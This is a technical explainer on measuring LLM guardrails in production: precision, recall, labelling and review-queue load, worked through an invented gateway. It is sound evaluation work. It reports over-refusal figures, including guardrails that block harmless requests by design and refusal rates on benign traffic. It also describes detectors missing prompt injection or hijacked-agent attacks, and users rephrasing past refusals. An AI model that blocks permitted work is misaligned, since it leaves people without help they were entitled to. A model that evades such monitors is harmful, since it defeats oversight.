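# Measuring LLM guardrails in production: precision, recall and review-queue load by route and language

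## What a guardrail decides and what the gateway records

A guardrail is an automatic check on a large language model. It reads what users send to the model, what the model sends back, or the commands the model issues to other software, and it can allow the material, change it or block it. A shop might put one on its support chat to stop people from getting instructions for cloning a bank card. Guardrails can also keep an assistant to its purpose. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Uber, describes guardrails that turn away unrelated questions, such as a medical question put to an assistant for booking rides.

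The detector is the part of a guardrail that checks whether a request breaks the policy. It can be a list of forbidden words, a pattern that matches card numbers, a small classifier, or a second language model with the policy in its instructions. Many detectors produce a score, which a threshold turns into a verdict. A flag is a verdict that the request breaks the policy. What happens after a flag is a separate decision, and one detector can serve many guardrails. For example, Uber runs a single classifier for all its assistants and gives it a different list of permitted requests for each.

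Guardrails usually run in a gateway, the server through which an organisation's calls to language models pass. Liao, in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, describes Cloudflare's gateway as a proxy between an application and its model providers. A route is one path through the gateway, such as the one for a particular application or tool, with its own users and checks. The gateway can only check what passes through it. Redpanda's gateway documentation, *Review Blocked Requests*, warns that requests sent straight to the model provider are not evaluated.

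### One request from end to end

A customer asks a shop's support chat where a parcel is. The chat application sends the text to the gateway, which identifies the application and therefore which route's rules apply. The guardrail then checks the input. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a service that runs all the configured policies on the input in parallel to save time. If any of them leads the guardrail to block the question, the service sends the customer a fixed message and discards the model's work. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and the guardrail checks that too. The service then returns the answer unchanged, masks the sensitive parts, or replaces it with the fixed message. AWS charges only for the input check when the guardrail blocks the question, but for both checks and the model call when it blocks the answer.

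In Liao's example of a block at the input, a user asks OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini how to steal company data without getting caught. Llama Guard, Meta's model for classifying harmful text, classifies the prompt as "Non-Violent Crimes". The gateway is set to block that category, so the prompt never reaches OpenAI and the user sees "Prompt blocked due to security configurations".

A denial is a request the user sees blocked. When Redpanda's gateway denies a request, a person in a chat window receives the blocked message as though it were the model's reply, while a software agent usually gets an error code. The gateway also denies a request without a flag when it cannot complete the check. Grafana's monitoring product, which has its own checks, lets such requests through by default, according to its manual, *Set up guards*.

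### The four possible outcomes

Here a violating request means one that breaks the policy as a careful human reviewer would apply it, and every other request counts as harmless. Some requests are hard to label under this definition. Pal and colleagues tested their guardrail on messages that joined a legitimate request to a forbidden one, such as a valid booking followed by an instruction to leak data. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. The measured rate of wrongful blocks across the whole test was 17.1% when the researchers labelled these messages as ones to approve and 3.6% when they labelled them as ones to block, although the guardrail's decisions were the same. If a team hasn't settled such questions in writing, its error rates will change when a new reviewer starts.

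With the rule fixed, each request that received a verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Violating | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Not flagged** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Four ratios follow from the counts in the cells:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged requests that are violating.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of violating requests that the detector flags.
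- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless requests that the detector flags.
- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all requests that are violating.

People often confuse precision with the false positive rate, since both get worse when the detector flags harmless requests. The false positive rate divides those mistaken flags by all harmless requests, usually a very large number, while precision is the share of flags that are correct. Pal and colleagues call the false positive rate the "false-blocked rate" and one minus recall the "false-approved rate".

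The unit of counting also has to stay the same. Pal and colleagues score each user message and each reply separately. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) scores each finished session once, as a whole. A rate per message and a rate per session are different quantities, even for the same detector.

### An invented gateway

The running example from here on is an invented gateway, with mostly round numbers so that readers can redo the arithmetic. It checks 1,000,000 requests a week on two routes. A customer-support chat receives 900,000 of them, of which 900 (0.1%) are violating. An internal coding assistant receives the other 100,000, of which 2,000 (2%) are violating. The unit is the request, and a request counts as flagged if either the input check or the output check flags it. On both routes, the detector has a recall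 of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The gateway denies every flagged request and sends it to human reviewers. For now, every request gets a verdict.

| Requests per week | Support chat | Coding assistant | Whole gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged, violating (TP) | 720 | 1,600 | 2,320 |
| Flagged, harmless (FP) | 4,496 | 490 | 4,986 |
| Not flagged, violating (FN) | 180 | 400 | 580 |
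| Not flagged, harmless (TN) | 894,604 | 97,510 | 992,114 |

Giving both routes the same recall and false positive rate is a generous simplification, because a real detector will usually do better on one kind of text than on another. Even with equal rates, most flags are wrong on the chat route and right on the coding assistant.

The table also shows why accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is of little use here. The detector gets 99.44% of the week's requests right, but a guardrail that never flagged anything would get 99.71% right, because only 2,900 of the million requests are violating.

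### What the log has to hold

Nobody can fill in such a table for a real gateway unless the gateway wrote down the right things when each request passed. Every measure in the later sections draws on some of these fields:

| Field | What it holds | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | when the request arrived | any comparison between dates |
| Route | the application, endpoint or tool | results by route |
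| Language | the language of the request | results by language |
| Detector | the rule or model that gave the verdict | tracing an error to its cause |
| Verdict, or reason for none | flagged, not flagged, or why no valid judgement exists | precision, recall, missing verdicts |
| Score | the detector's number before the threshold | trying out another threshold |
| Policy version | the exact rules, thresholds and detector model | comparisons across changes |
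| Action taken | allowed, changed, blocked, or only logged | counting denials |
| Latency | the time the check added | slow or timed-out checks |
| User identifier | a code that stays the same for one person without naming them | what users do after a denial |
| Reviewer's label and its date | the human judgement and when it came | precision, recall, the age of the queue |

Verdict and action need separate fields because a flag does not always lead to a block. In shadow mode, a guardrail checks live traffic and logs its verdicts, but nothing acts on them. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls this detect mode and lists it beside blocking and masking. TrueFoundry's gateway calls it audit mode, and its metrics label a request that the guardrail would have stopped "audit_mode_blocked". Vendors also use "flagged" differently. TrueFoundry's "flagged"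 requests are those the guardrail blocked, while in the log of another gateway, LiteLLM, the status "guardrail_flagged" means that the guardrail recorded a violation and let the request through. Adding the two products' "flagged" counts therefore combines blocked requests with allowed ones.

The policy version can be hard to record. Uber copies a policy's lists into a snapshot when the policy goes live, and later edits don't change the snapshot. Customers of a managed service have less control. AWS automatically updates the models behind its guardrails from time to time, so the detector can change while the customer's configuration stays the same. The date of the request may then be the only clue to which version ran.

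Three gateways already log part of this record, according to their documentation. LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification* includes the time, a hash of the caller's key, an optional identifier for the end user, and the name and duration of each guardrail that ran. Its status field distinguishes a guardrail that passed the content from one that "failed_to_respond" and from a request on which none ran, so an operator can count missing verdicts. The route field holds the address of the interface the request called, which two applications can share, so an operator may need the key or the team name to tell them apart. Kong's *AI Gateway audit log reference* gives more detail on versions. For an AWS guardrail, it lists the identifier and version, separate latencies for input and output, the reason for a block and the policy that caused it. The user identifier in those guardrail fields is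 that of the caller whose request the guardrail blocked, which helps little in tracing someone whose second attempt got through. Cloudflare's *Logging* lists the prompt, response, time, status and duration, plus the action and matched policy for rules against data leaks.

None of the three lists a language or a reviewer's label, so an operator has to add both. An operator can work out the language later only if the gateway kept the text. Cloudflare, for example, lets an application turn off text storage while keeping the rest of the log entry, and there are good privacy reasons to do so. Uber's compromise is to leave raw prompts out of routine metrics and keep only a sample, with restricted access and a deletion date. If the text isn't kept, the language has to be logged when the request passes through the gateway.

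The label needs a link back to the original entry, and that link can be missing as well. Google Cloud records the user's identity and the guardrail's verdict in separate logs, and its *Correlate Model Armor logs with Gemini Enterprise logs* provides a script that matches them by reformatting their tokens. Liao describes a simpler arrangement at Cloudflare, where each safety evaluation includes the identifier of its request.

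Of the recorded fields, only the reviewer's label makes it possible to calculate error rates. A block rate can double because attacks doubled or because the detector got worse, and a log without labels looks the same in both cases. Pal and colleagues write that, in their own monitoring, block rates and disagreements between a shadow policy and the active one help find examples to investigate, but estimating error requires examples with known labels or an independent ruling.

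### Why a score from before launch is not enough

Teams test guardrails on labeled prompts before release. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* runs four configurations of an example chatbot over 215 curated interactions, and the share of policy violations detected rises from 75% with no guardrail to about 99% with three layers. Such a test is a reasonable way to choose a configuration, but it cannot predict how many of next week's flags will be wrong, because the makers of a curated set choose its share of violations. In the eleven detector evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in test sets that contained both these and normal samples. They then tested their own detector, which had a respectable AUROC of 0.879 (the chance that it scores a random attack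 above a random harmless session), at an attack rate of 2%. Its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Recall and the false positive rate can also change on new text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained prompt classifiers on collections of public datasets and found that standard testing gave a score 8 to 16.5 points higher than testing on a dataset the classifier had never seen. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guardrail models, and the one with the best overall accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on newly written ones. There were only 145 new prompts, and another model lost just 6.5 points, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the detector, and a team cannot know in advance how large its own will be. A fixed set of prompts also lacks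 a review queue and users who rephrase after a denial. Every prompt in a benchmark has a known answer, while the invented gateway lets through 992,694 requests each week that no reviewer has looked at.

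## Precision, and why it changes with the share of violating requests

An operator looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, and precision is the answer. It depends on the prevalence p, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Out of all requests, a share pr are violating and get a flag, and a share (1 − p)f are harmless and get one anyway. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives:

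precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

On the invented gateway's support chat, p is 0.001, r is 0.8 and f is 0.005. Correct flags make up 0.0008 of the traffic and mistaken ones 0.004995, so precision is 0.0008 / 0.005795, or 13.8%. That week, 720 of about 5,216 flags were correct. On the coding assistant, p is 0.02 and r and f are the same, so precision is 0.016 / 0.0209, or 76.6%. Reviewers on the chat route dismiss about six flags for every correct one, while those on the coding assistant dismiss about one flag in four.

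Precision for the whole gateway is 2,320 out of 7,306, or 31.8%, but neither route has a precision close to that. The overall figure is an average of the two routes' precisions weighted by their number of flags, and 71% of the flags come from the chat. It therefore changes when the mix of traffic changes. If use of the coding assistant doubled and nothing else changed, overall precision would rise to 41.7%, and someone would probably mistake this for an improvement in the detector.

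The formula is easier to follow in odds. The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that any request is violating, p / (1 − p), multiplied by r / f. For this detector r / f is 160, which is a strong signal, but on the chat route the odds that a request is violating are 1 to 999, so the odds that a flag is correct are only about 1 to 6.

| Prevalence | Precision | Mistaken flags per correct flag |
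|---|---|---|
| 8% | 93.3% | 0.07 |
| 2% (coding assistant) | 76.6% | 0.3 |
| 0.62% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.1% (support chat) | 13.8% | 6.2 |
| 0.01% | 1.6% | 62 |

Improving recall raises precision only slightly at the bottom of this table. If the detector flagged every violating request on the chat route, precision would rise from 13.8% to 16.7%. For half of the flags to be correct at the present recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to 0.08%.

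The same pattern appears in a live product. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot, using conversations from real users. Clinicians who did not know the automatic verdicts read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found content about suicide or self-harm in 6 of them. A language model acting as judge had flagged all 6, along with 5 of the other 594, giving a false positive rate of 0.84% and a precision of 6 out of 11, or 54.5%.

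Precision should always be reported with the prevalence it was calculated for. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, reports precision at a prevalence of 8%, an estimate of the share of malicious queries in real deployments. That precision doesn't apply to an operator whose own rate is 0.1%. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that the precision of the detector described earlier falls from 0.076 at an attack rate of 2% to 0.004 at 0.1%, or one correct alert in 250.

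The formula also treats f as fixed for a given detector, but f depends on how much the harmless text looks like a violation. In tests at 2% prevalence, Abbasi and colleagues got a precision of 0.117 when every negative was an ordinary harmless session, and 0.039 when every negative was a "hard" one, which the detector flagged more often. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions. One detector scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines precision and recall, on test data like its training data. It still flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects, collected from public sources. The researchers chose those prompts to be difficult, so a third is not an estimate of the rate in production. But a gateway for a security company would carry many such prompts, and its operator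 would be wrong to use the f from a vendor's test in the formula.

### Labelling a sample of flags

An operator can measure precision without knowing p, r or f. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, call this statistically simple, because it requires only labeling a random sample of what the system flagged and computing the share that was correct. Recall is harder to measure because it requires looking for violations among unflagged requests.

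For the support chat, the team lists the week's 5,216 flags, draws 200 at random and has reviewers apply the written policy to each. Suppose they find 28 violating requests. The estimated precision is 14%, with a standard error of √(0.14 × 0.86 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval is roughly 10% to 20%. The width depends on how many flags the reviewers label and barely on how many exist, so 200 labels would give about the same width for 50,000 flags. Halving the width takes four times as many labels. An interval of 10% to 20% is narrow enough to show that most of the blocked customers had not asked for anything forbidden, but too wide to detect a change from 14% to 17% the following month.

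A very small sample tells you almost nothing about precision. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used three language models to sort thousands of security incidents into categories, then checked the results by hand. Estimated precision ranged from 93% in the best categories to 13% in the worst. One category had only one checked incident, and the 90% interval for its precision runs from 3% to 78%.

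Teams often label a fixed number of flags from each route or category so that small ones get enough labels. This is sensible, but the combined precision then needs to be weighted by each group's share of all flags. Say the team labels 200 flags from each of the gateway's routes and finds 28 violating on the chat and 153 on the coding assistant. Pooling them gives 181 out of 400, or 45%. Weighting each route by its real share of the flags gives 31.9%, close to the true 31.8%. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) applied the same correction to a word list that flags abusive messages to chatbots, labelling up to 80 flags in most categories. Weighting by the number of flags in each category raised precision from 37.6% to 39.5%. The change was small only by luck, since precision in single categories ranged from 1.3% to 82.4%.

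Reviewers also need to see everything the detector saw, but that study stored only the first 600 characters of each message. In 13% of the sampled messages, the words that triggered the flag came later, so the judge, a language model, assessed text that did not contain the reason for the flag. Excluding those messages raised the sample's precision to 40.0%.

Many teams already have human judgements on some flags, from appeals or from whatever reviewers reached last week, but neither source is a random sample, so neither gives a reliable estimate of precision. Suppose that on the chat route 5% of wrongly blocked users appeal and 1% of rightly blocked ones do. The team receives about 232 appeals and upholds 7 of the blocks. If it calculates precision from the appeals alone, it gets 3%. If it counts every block without a successful appeal as correct, it gets 96%. The true figure is 13.8%, which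 the team cannot work out from the appeals because it does not know how likely each group is to appeal. Reviewers who start with the highest-scoring flags see the most obvious violations first, so precision among the finished items is too high (the section on the review queue covers how unread items affect the other measures).

### When reviewers disagree

The interval around 14% covers only sampling error. It assumes that all 200 labels are correct, but there is good evidence that a fair number would be wrong.

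*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, had ten people judge each sampled item against the relevant safety rule. Individual judgements matched the benchmark's labels, which a language model had produced, 81.6% of the time overall and 72.6% of the time for model responses. The majority judgement matched the label for 82.7% of responses. Language models also disagree with each other as labellers. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared pairs of models labelling the same safety dataset and found that they conflicted on 10% to 20% of samples, including when both models came from the same family. The paper predicts more disagreement between people.

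If two equally good reviewers make independent mistakes, a 10% rate of disagreement means that each is wrong about 5% of the time, and 20% means about 11%. Suppose reviewers get one label in ten wrong. Of the 200 sampled chat flags, 172 are harmless, and the reviewers call about 17 of these violating. They also dismiss about 3 of the 28 real violations. They therefore count 42 violations and estimate precision at 21%, which is outside the interval and 1.5 times the true value of 14%. In general, if q is the true precision and e the error rate, the measured value is q + e(1 − 2q), so labelling errors pull the estimate toward 50%. Labelling more flags does not reduce this bias. On the coding assistant, where most flags are correct, the same reviewers would lower the estimate from 76.5% to 71.2%.

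When there are few flags, a single label can change precision a lot. If the clinicians in the Ash audit had changed their label on one of the 11 flagged conversations, precision would have gone from 54.5% to either 45.5% or 63.6%. Even these careful reviewers sometimes disagreed. Elsewhere in the audit, two of them agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, and a third clinical psychologist settled the 11 on which they differed.

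High agreement can also mislead when nearly everything is harmless. Wei and colleagues had two people look for personal attacks in 100 Reddit comments, and the two agreed on 96. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.69. For example, both figures would fit if each person marked 7 comments as attacks and 5 of those were the same. They would then have agreed that 91 comments were harmless, but agreed on only 5 of the 9 that at least one of them marked as an attack.

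Some of this is disagreement about the rule, as with the mixed messages in Uber's test, and more care won't fix it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) tested a classifier that decides whether a security rule written in a coding agent's instructions has a matching built-in control. Two annotators independently labelled 180 rules without seeing the classifier's output. The classifier's precision was 0.350 (interval 0.219 to 0.488) under a strict definition of a match and 0.894 (interval 0.816 to 0.958) under a looser one.

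The remedies take little work compared with the confusion they prevent. Lambros and Wilson had their reviewer judge each incident from the text alone before seeing the models' answers, so that those answers could not influence the judgment. A team can also give each sampled flag to two reviewers and publish the resulting range of precision. If both reviewers call 20 of the 200 flags violating and disagree on another 16, precision lies between 10% and 18%, depending on how a third reviewer decides those 16. A wide range is a sign that the policy needs rewriting before anyone adjusts the detector.

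### Figures that appear in place of precision

Labelling requests takes work, and companies often publish numbers about their live guardrails that they can compute from logs without labels. The block rate is the share of all requests that the guardrail blocks. The refusal rate is similar but may include requests that the model refused. On the invented support chat, the block rate is 0.58% and the false positive rate is 0.5%, but 86% of the blocks are mistaken.

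Precision depends on the share of harmful conversations as well as on recall and the false positive rate. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after responding. The method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a false positive rate of 1%. If the stronger classifier's verdicts were all correct, which is a generous assumption, precision would be 61% with one harmful conversation in 50 and 7% with one in 1,000.

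Probably the best-known production refusal rates are those for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company trained from written rules to block content about weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that a version covering chemical weapons raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The researchers compared the guarded and unguarded model on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and the difference was about 19 conversations. Requests that the model would have refused by itself don't count toward this figure, even if the classifier was right to block them. The increase was not statistically significant in a sample of that size, according to the accompanying announcement, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

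*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successor system would have refused 0.05% of all queries when run in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The earlier paper's 0.38% counted conversations rather than queries and subtracted what the model would have refused anyway. The two figures also come from different models and periods. *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists 0.073% for a "last generation" system with separate input and output classifiers, which is the 2025 paper's design with different settings. Most of the apparent fall from 0.38% to 0.05% may therefore come from how and where the teams measured, though a real improvement is also likely.

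Neither number is a precision, because neither separates correct refusals from mistaken ones. At a rate of 0.05%, a million queries produce 500 refusals. If 5 of those were attempts to obtain weapons information, precision would be 1%, and if 400 were, it would be 80%. The wording used for these figures makes this easy to miss. Sharma and colleagues call the refusal of about 44% of traffic by an early prototype a "false-positive rate", and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". This is a fair approximation when violations are very rare, because nearly all the traffic is harmless. But it ignores the small number of correct refusals, which is needed to calculate precision.

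A refusal rate is still useful because users notice blocks, and the rate gives an upper bound on how many harmless queries the system can be blocking. This system refuses few queries, so the bound is low.

### Rare and severe harm

A team guarding against a rare threat such as biological weapons can object that precision is an unfair test. If one request in a million is violating, a detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 0.01% has a precision of about 1%, and almost nobody would call that a bad detector. Anthropic made a similar decision when it released its model Claude Fable 5, accepting what it called a high number of false positives on biology questions because misuse could be catastrophic. In another post, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around forbidden content, where classifiers deliberately block some benign requests, and says it made this margin larger for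 Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The objection is correct that no level of precision is bad in itself, but an operator should still report it, because justifying the blocks requires both the precision and the harm of each kind of error. If P is the precision, each correct flag comes with an average of (1 − P) / P mistaken ones. Blocking is worthwhile when preventing one violation is worth more than avoiding that many wrongful blocks. This ratio is 0.3 for the invented coding assistant, so blocking is easy to defend. It is 6.2 for the support chat, which is fine for card fraud and doubtful for mild rudeness. For the detector of Abbasi and colleagues at an attack rate of 0.1%, it is 249. A team that believes a missed attack is worse than 249 interrupted sessions can say so, and others can then dispute that judgment.

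The overall ratio of mistaken to correct flags can look acceptable even when the ratio for a threshold change does not. Suppose the team lowers the threshold on the chat route, which raises recall from 80% to 90% and the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1.5%. There are now about 17 mistaken flags for each correct one, which the team might accept. But the change added 90 correct flags and 8,991 mistaken ones, or about 100 wrongful blocks for each extra violation caught. This second ratio is the one to weigh against the harm prevented. Nobody can estimate the harm of a catastrophe exactly, and a high enough estimate would justify any number of wrongful blocks, so it helps to write down the acceptable ratio before seeing the results.

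The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue for reading this as precision and recall, reported separately. A mistaken removal interferes with somebody's freedom of expression, while a missed one leaves discriminatory content in place, and a single combined score would hide which error a platform is more willing to make.

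The harm from a mistaken flag also depends on what happens next. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes get past a model's refusal by rephrasing, while a request blocked at the gateway never reaches the model. In the Ash audit a flag sent the conversation to a clinician, so Stamatis and colleagues deliberately favoured recall. Fable 5 hands blocked biology questions to a less capable model. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, a lightweight first stage passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and fewer than 1% of those exchanges end in a refusal. The invented support chat could also add a second check. If that check cleared 90% of the harmless flags and kept 95% of the violating ones, the gateway would block 684 violating requests and about 450 harmless ones, a precision of 60%, but it would let through 36 more violations each week.

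## Recall, and the violations nobody flagged

Reviewing every flag in the queue does not measure recall. On the invented support chat, reviewers would read 5,216 flags in a week and confirm 720 violations. Another 180 violations are among the 894,784 requests that the gateway allowed, which nobody reads. A team that calculates recall from its labelled requests gets 720 out of 720, or 100%. It would also get 100% with a much worse detector, because reviewers label only what the detector flagged.

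Statisticians call this verification bias, and it is a familiar problem in medical testing. If doctors order a biopsy only for patients with a positive screening test, their study contains none of the cancers the test missed, and the test appears to catch every cancer. A few reported misses correct little of this bias. If complaints reveal 20 of the 180 missed violations, the team's measured recall becomes 720 out of 740, or 97%, which is more believable than 100% but still far above the true 80%.

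The same bias can hide a better detector's advantage. If the team builds a test set from last year's confirmed flags, the old detector has caught every item in it, so a new detector can at best tie. *AB/BA analysis* (Petegrosso, Baderdinni and colleagues, 2022) describes a milder form of this at Amazon with wake-word detectors, which listen for a smart speaker's name and, for privacy, keep a recording only when they detect it. On recordings that current or earlier models had collected, a new model's recall was 3% higher than the old model's. When the test also included recordings that the new model had collected from customers, its recall was 16% higher.

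### Sampling the allowed requests

The direct remedy is to label a random sample of the allowed requests. If the gateway allowed N requests and a share q of them are violating, the detector missed qN violations, and:

recall = TP / (TP + qN)

On the support chat, q is about 0.02%, or one request in 5,000. To estimate q to within a relative error d at 95% confidence, reviewers have to label this many requests:

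n = 1.96² × (1 − q) / (d² × q)

For d = 20%, that is about 477,000 labels. At half a minute each, measuring a single week would take one person about two working years. (Such a sample covers more than half of the week's allowed traffic, and correcting for this lowers the number to about 311,000. The calculations below omit this correction.) So many labels are needed almost entirely because violations are rare. Wei and colleagues calculate that the same precision takes 1,532 labels when 5.9% of the items are violating and 95,941 when 0.1% are.

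Few teams need an estimate that exact. An error of 20% in the number of misses puts recall between 77% and 83%. If the team accepts an error of 50%, recall is between 73% and 89%, and the estimate needs about 76,000 labels. Spread over a quarter, those labels come to about 5,900 a week, not far above the number of flags the reviewers already read. The result is then an average over 13 weeks, and the detector may have changed during that time. The count of true positives also has to be accurate. If the team has labelled only 200 flags and knows precision only to within 10% to 20%, recall could be between 74% and 85% even if the misses are counted exactly.

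Small samples usually contain no violations, but this is weak evidence that recall is high. By the rule of three, if n random labels turn up no violations, the 95% upper limit on q is about 3/n, the value at which the chance of a clean sample, (1 − q)ⁿ, falls to 5%. If the team labels 1,000 allowed chat requests, it has an 82% chance of finding no violations. The upper limit on q would then be 0.3%, so the guardrail could have missed as many as 2,684 violations, and recall could be as low as 21%.

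The rule also applies to recall itself when there are few known violations. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, using generated test conversations. An automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human readers found 23 defects, such as items in the cart that nobody had ordered. Catching zero out of 23 means that the gate's recall was probably below 13%. The language model that judged the conversations had noticed many such problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so the notes had no effect. An operator who measures the detector's recall should therefore also check that a flag leads to a block. A perfect score on a small sample is also weak evidence. In the Ash audit described earlier, the judge caught all 6 relevant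 conversations, which only rules out a recall below about 61%.

### Putting the labels where the misses are

Most of those 477,000 labels would go to requests about parcels and refunds. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, explain why this is wasteful. If a classifier is right about everything in a group, or wrong about everything in it, a single label tells you all there is to know about that group. Labels are worth most in mixed groups. Stratified sampling uses this idea, and the version that Wei and colleagues recommend works as follows:

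1. A second model scores every allowed request for how likely it is to be violating.
2. The team sorts the requests by score and splits them into bins. Bins with equal numbers of requests worked better than bins covering equal ranges of the score.
3. Reviewers label a small random pilot from each bin, which gives a rough violating share q_h for bin h.
4. The team divides the remaining labels among the bins in proportion to N_h × √(q_h(1 − q_h)), where N_h is the number of requests in the bin. Large bins and mixed bins get more.
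5. The team multiplies each bin's final share by N_h / N and adds up the results to get q.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the second model is, because humans label a random sample from each bin. A bad model only makes the process less efficient.

Suppose that on the support chat the 1% of allowed requests with the highest scores (8,948 of them) contain 150 of the 180 misses. The rule in step 4 would give this bin more labels than it has requests, so reviewers label all of it. The other 30 misses are spread over 885,836 requests, and about 79,000 labels there bring the error on the total down to 20%. This takes about 88,000 labels in total, less than a fifth of the number for random sampling. The reduction depends on the second model, because each miss it leaves outside the top 1% adds about 2,600 labels. The detector's own logged score is already available, but it doesn't help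 find violations that the detector scored as harmless, and a second model of the same kind may miss the same ones.

With only the top bin's 8,948 labels, the team knows of 150 misses, so recall is at most 720 out of 870, or 83%. The other 79,000 labels are needed only to show that recall isn't much lower, so a team that would replace the detector at 83% can skip them.

Pilots work poorly when violations are this rare. A pilot of 500 requests from the lower bin would almost always contain none, so the rule would give that bin no further labels. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary violating item and one harmless item to each pilot. Kumar and Raj point out that a small pilot leads to a bad allocation, while a large one uses most of the budget evenly across bins. They prefer to allocate in several rounds.

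Wei and colleagues tested stratified sampling on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. As a stand-in for a moderation system, they used a filter that removed any comment containing one of ten words. The filter classified 95% of all comments correctly, and 58% of the ones it removed were toxic, but its recall was 33%. Stratified sampling with the best settings needed about half as many labels as random sampling to place recall between 28.9% and 37.9%, but with the worst settings it needed no fewer.

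The researchers then tried the method on personal attacks in six Reddit forums, with a scoring model trained on a seventh. The saving was between 15% and 42%, which is probably closer to what an operator should expect than the saving in the invented example. Moderation recall ranged from 9.9% on r/politics to 83.6% on r/legaladvice. These are upper limits, because the researchers could not see the removed comments and counted every removal as correct. On r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove a lot of off-topic comments, the true figure may be much lower.

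### Letting a model write the labels

A language model can read all 894,784 allowed requests, which people can't. Suppose it catches 90% of the violations the detector missed and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless requests as violations. It would then mark 162 real misses and about 895 harmless requests. A team that counts all 1,057 as misses would estimate recall at 41%, half the true figure.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes fixing such estimates with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978. If the judge marks a share m of the requests, its recall is r and its false positive rate is f, then:

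q = (m − f) / (r − f)

Here m is 0.118%, so q is 0.018% divided by 89.9%, or 0.02%, which gives the correct 180 misses. But the team has to measure r and f on human-labelled examples, and a small error in f changes the result a lot. Estimating f at 0.08% instead of 0.1% gives 379 misses and a recall of 66%, and estimating it at 0.12% gives a negative number of misses. The correction also fails when the judge marks nothing, as Zhang, Wang and Lei note about their gate, because there is then no signal to correct.

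Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating r and f. The team labels a random subset by hand, measures how much the judge overcounts in it, and subtracts this from the judge's overall rate. For example, in a random 50,000 requests the judge marks 59 as violations and humans find 10. The judge overcounts by 49 in 50,000, or 0.098%. Subtracting this from the judge's overall rate of 0.118% again gives 0.02%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

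On the support chat, however, prediction-powered inference (PPI) has a standard error of about 128 misses, compared with 57 for an estimate that uses only the same 50,000 human labels. PPI does worse because the judge makes far more mistakes than there are violations. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor chosen to reduce the variance. Here the best factor is about 0.15, which reduces the number of human labels needed by only 14%.

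The judge is much more useful for deciding what people read. If reviewers label all 1,057 marked requests and about 48,000 of the others, they reach the 20% error that took 477,000 random labels. This is stratified sampling with two bins. Rafe and Das (2026) used a similar method in *Counting the Uncounted* to find crashes involving a pregnant person in five million Texas police reports. A word list picked out 6,840 reports. To estimate how many the list missed, they had a model read a random 499,306 of the remaining reports. It marked 45, of which people judged 42 and confirmed 14. Scaled up, this gives about 148 missed reports in the whole file and a recall of 97.3% for the word list. They deliberately applied the Rogan-Gladen correction only within the 6,840, because only about one report in a thousand is relevant in the whole file.

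The weak point is that the judge can also miss violations, which leaves the original problem at a smaller scale. Rafe and Das checked for missed cases by reading 1,446 reports that the model had not marked, including all those it had come closest to marking, and found none. They estimate that the model missed at most about 133 cases statewide among the reports where it was uncertain, which would still leave recall at about 95%.

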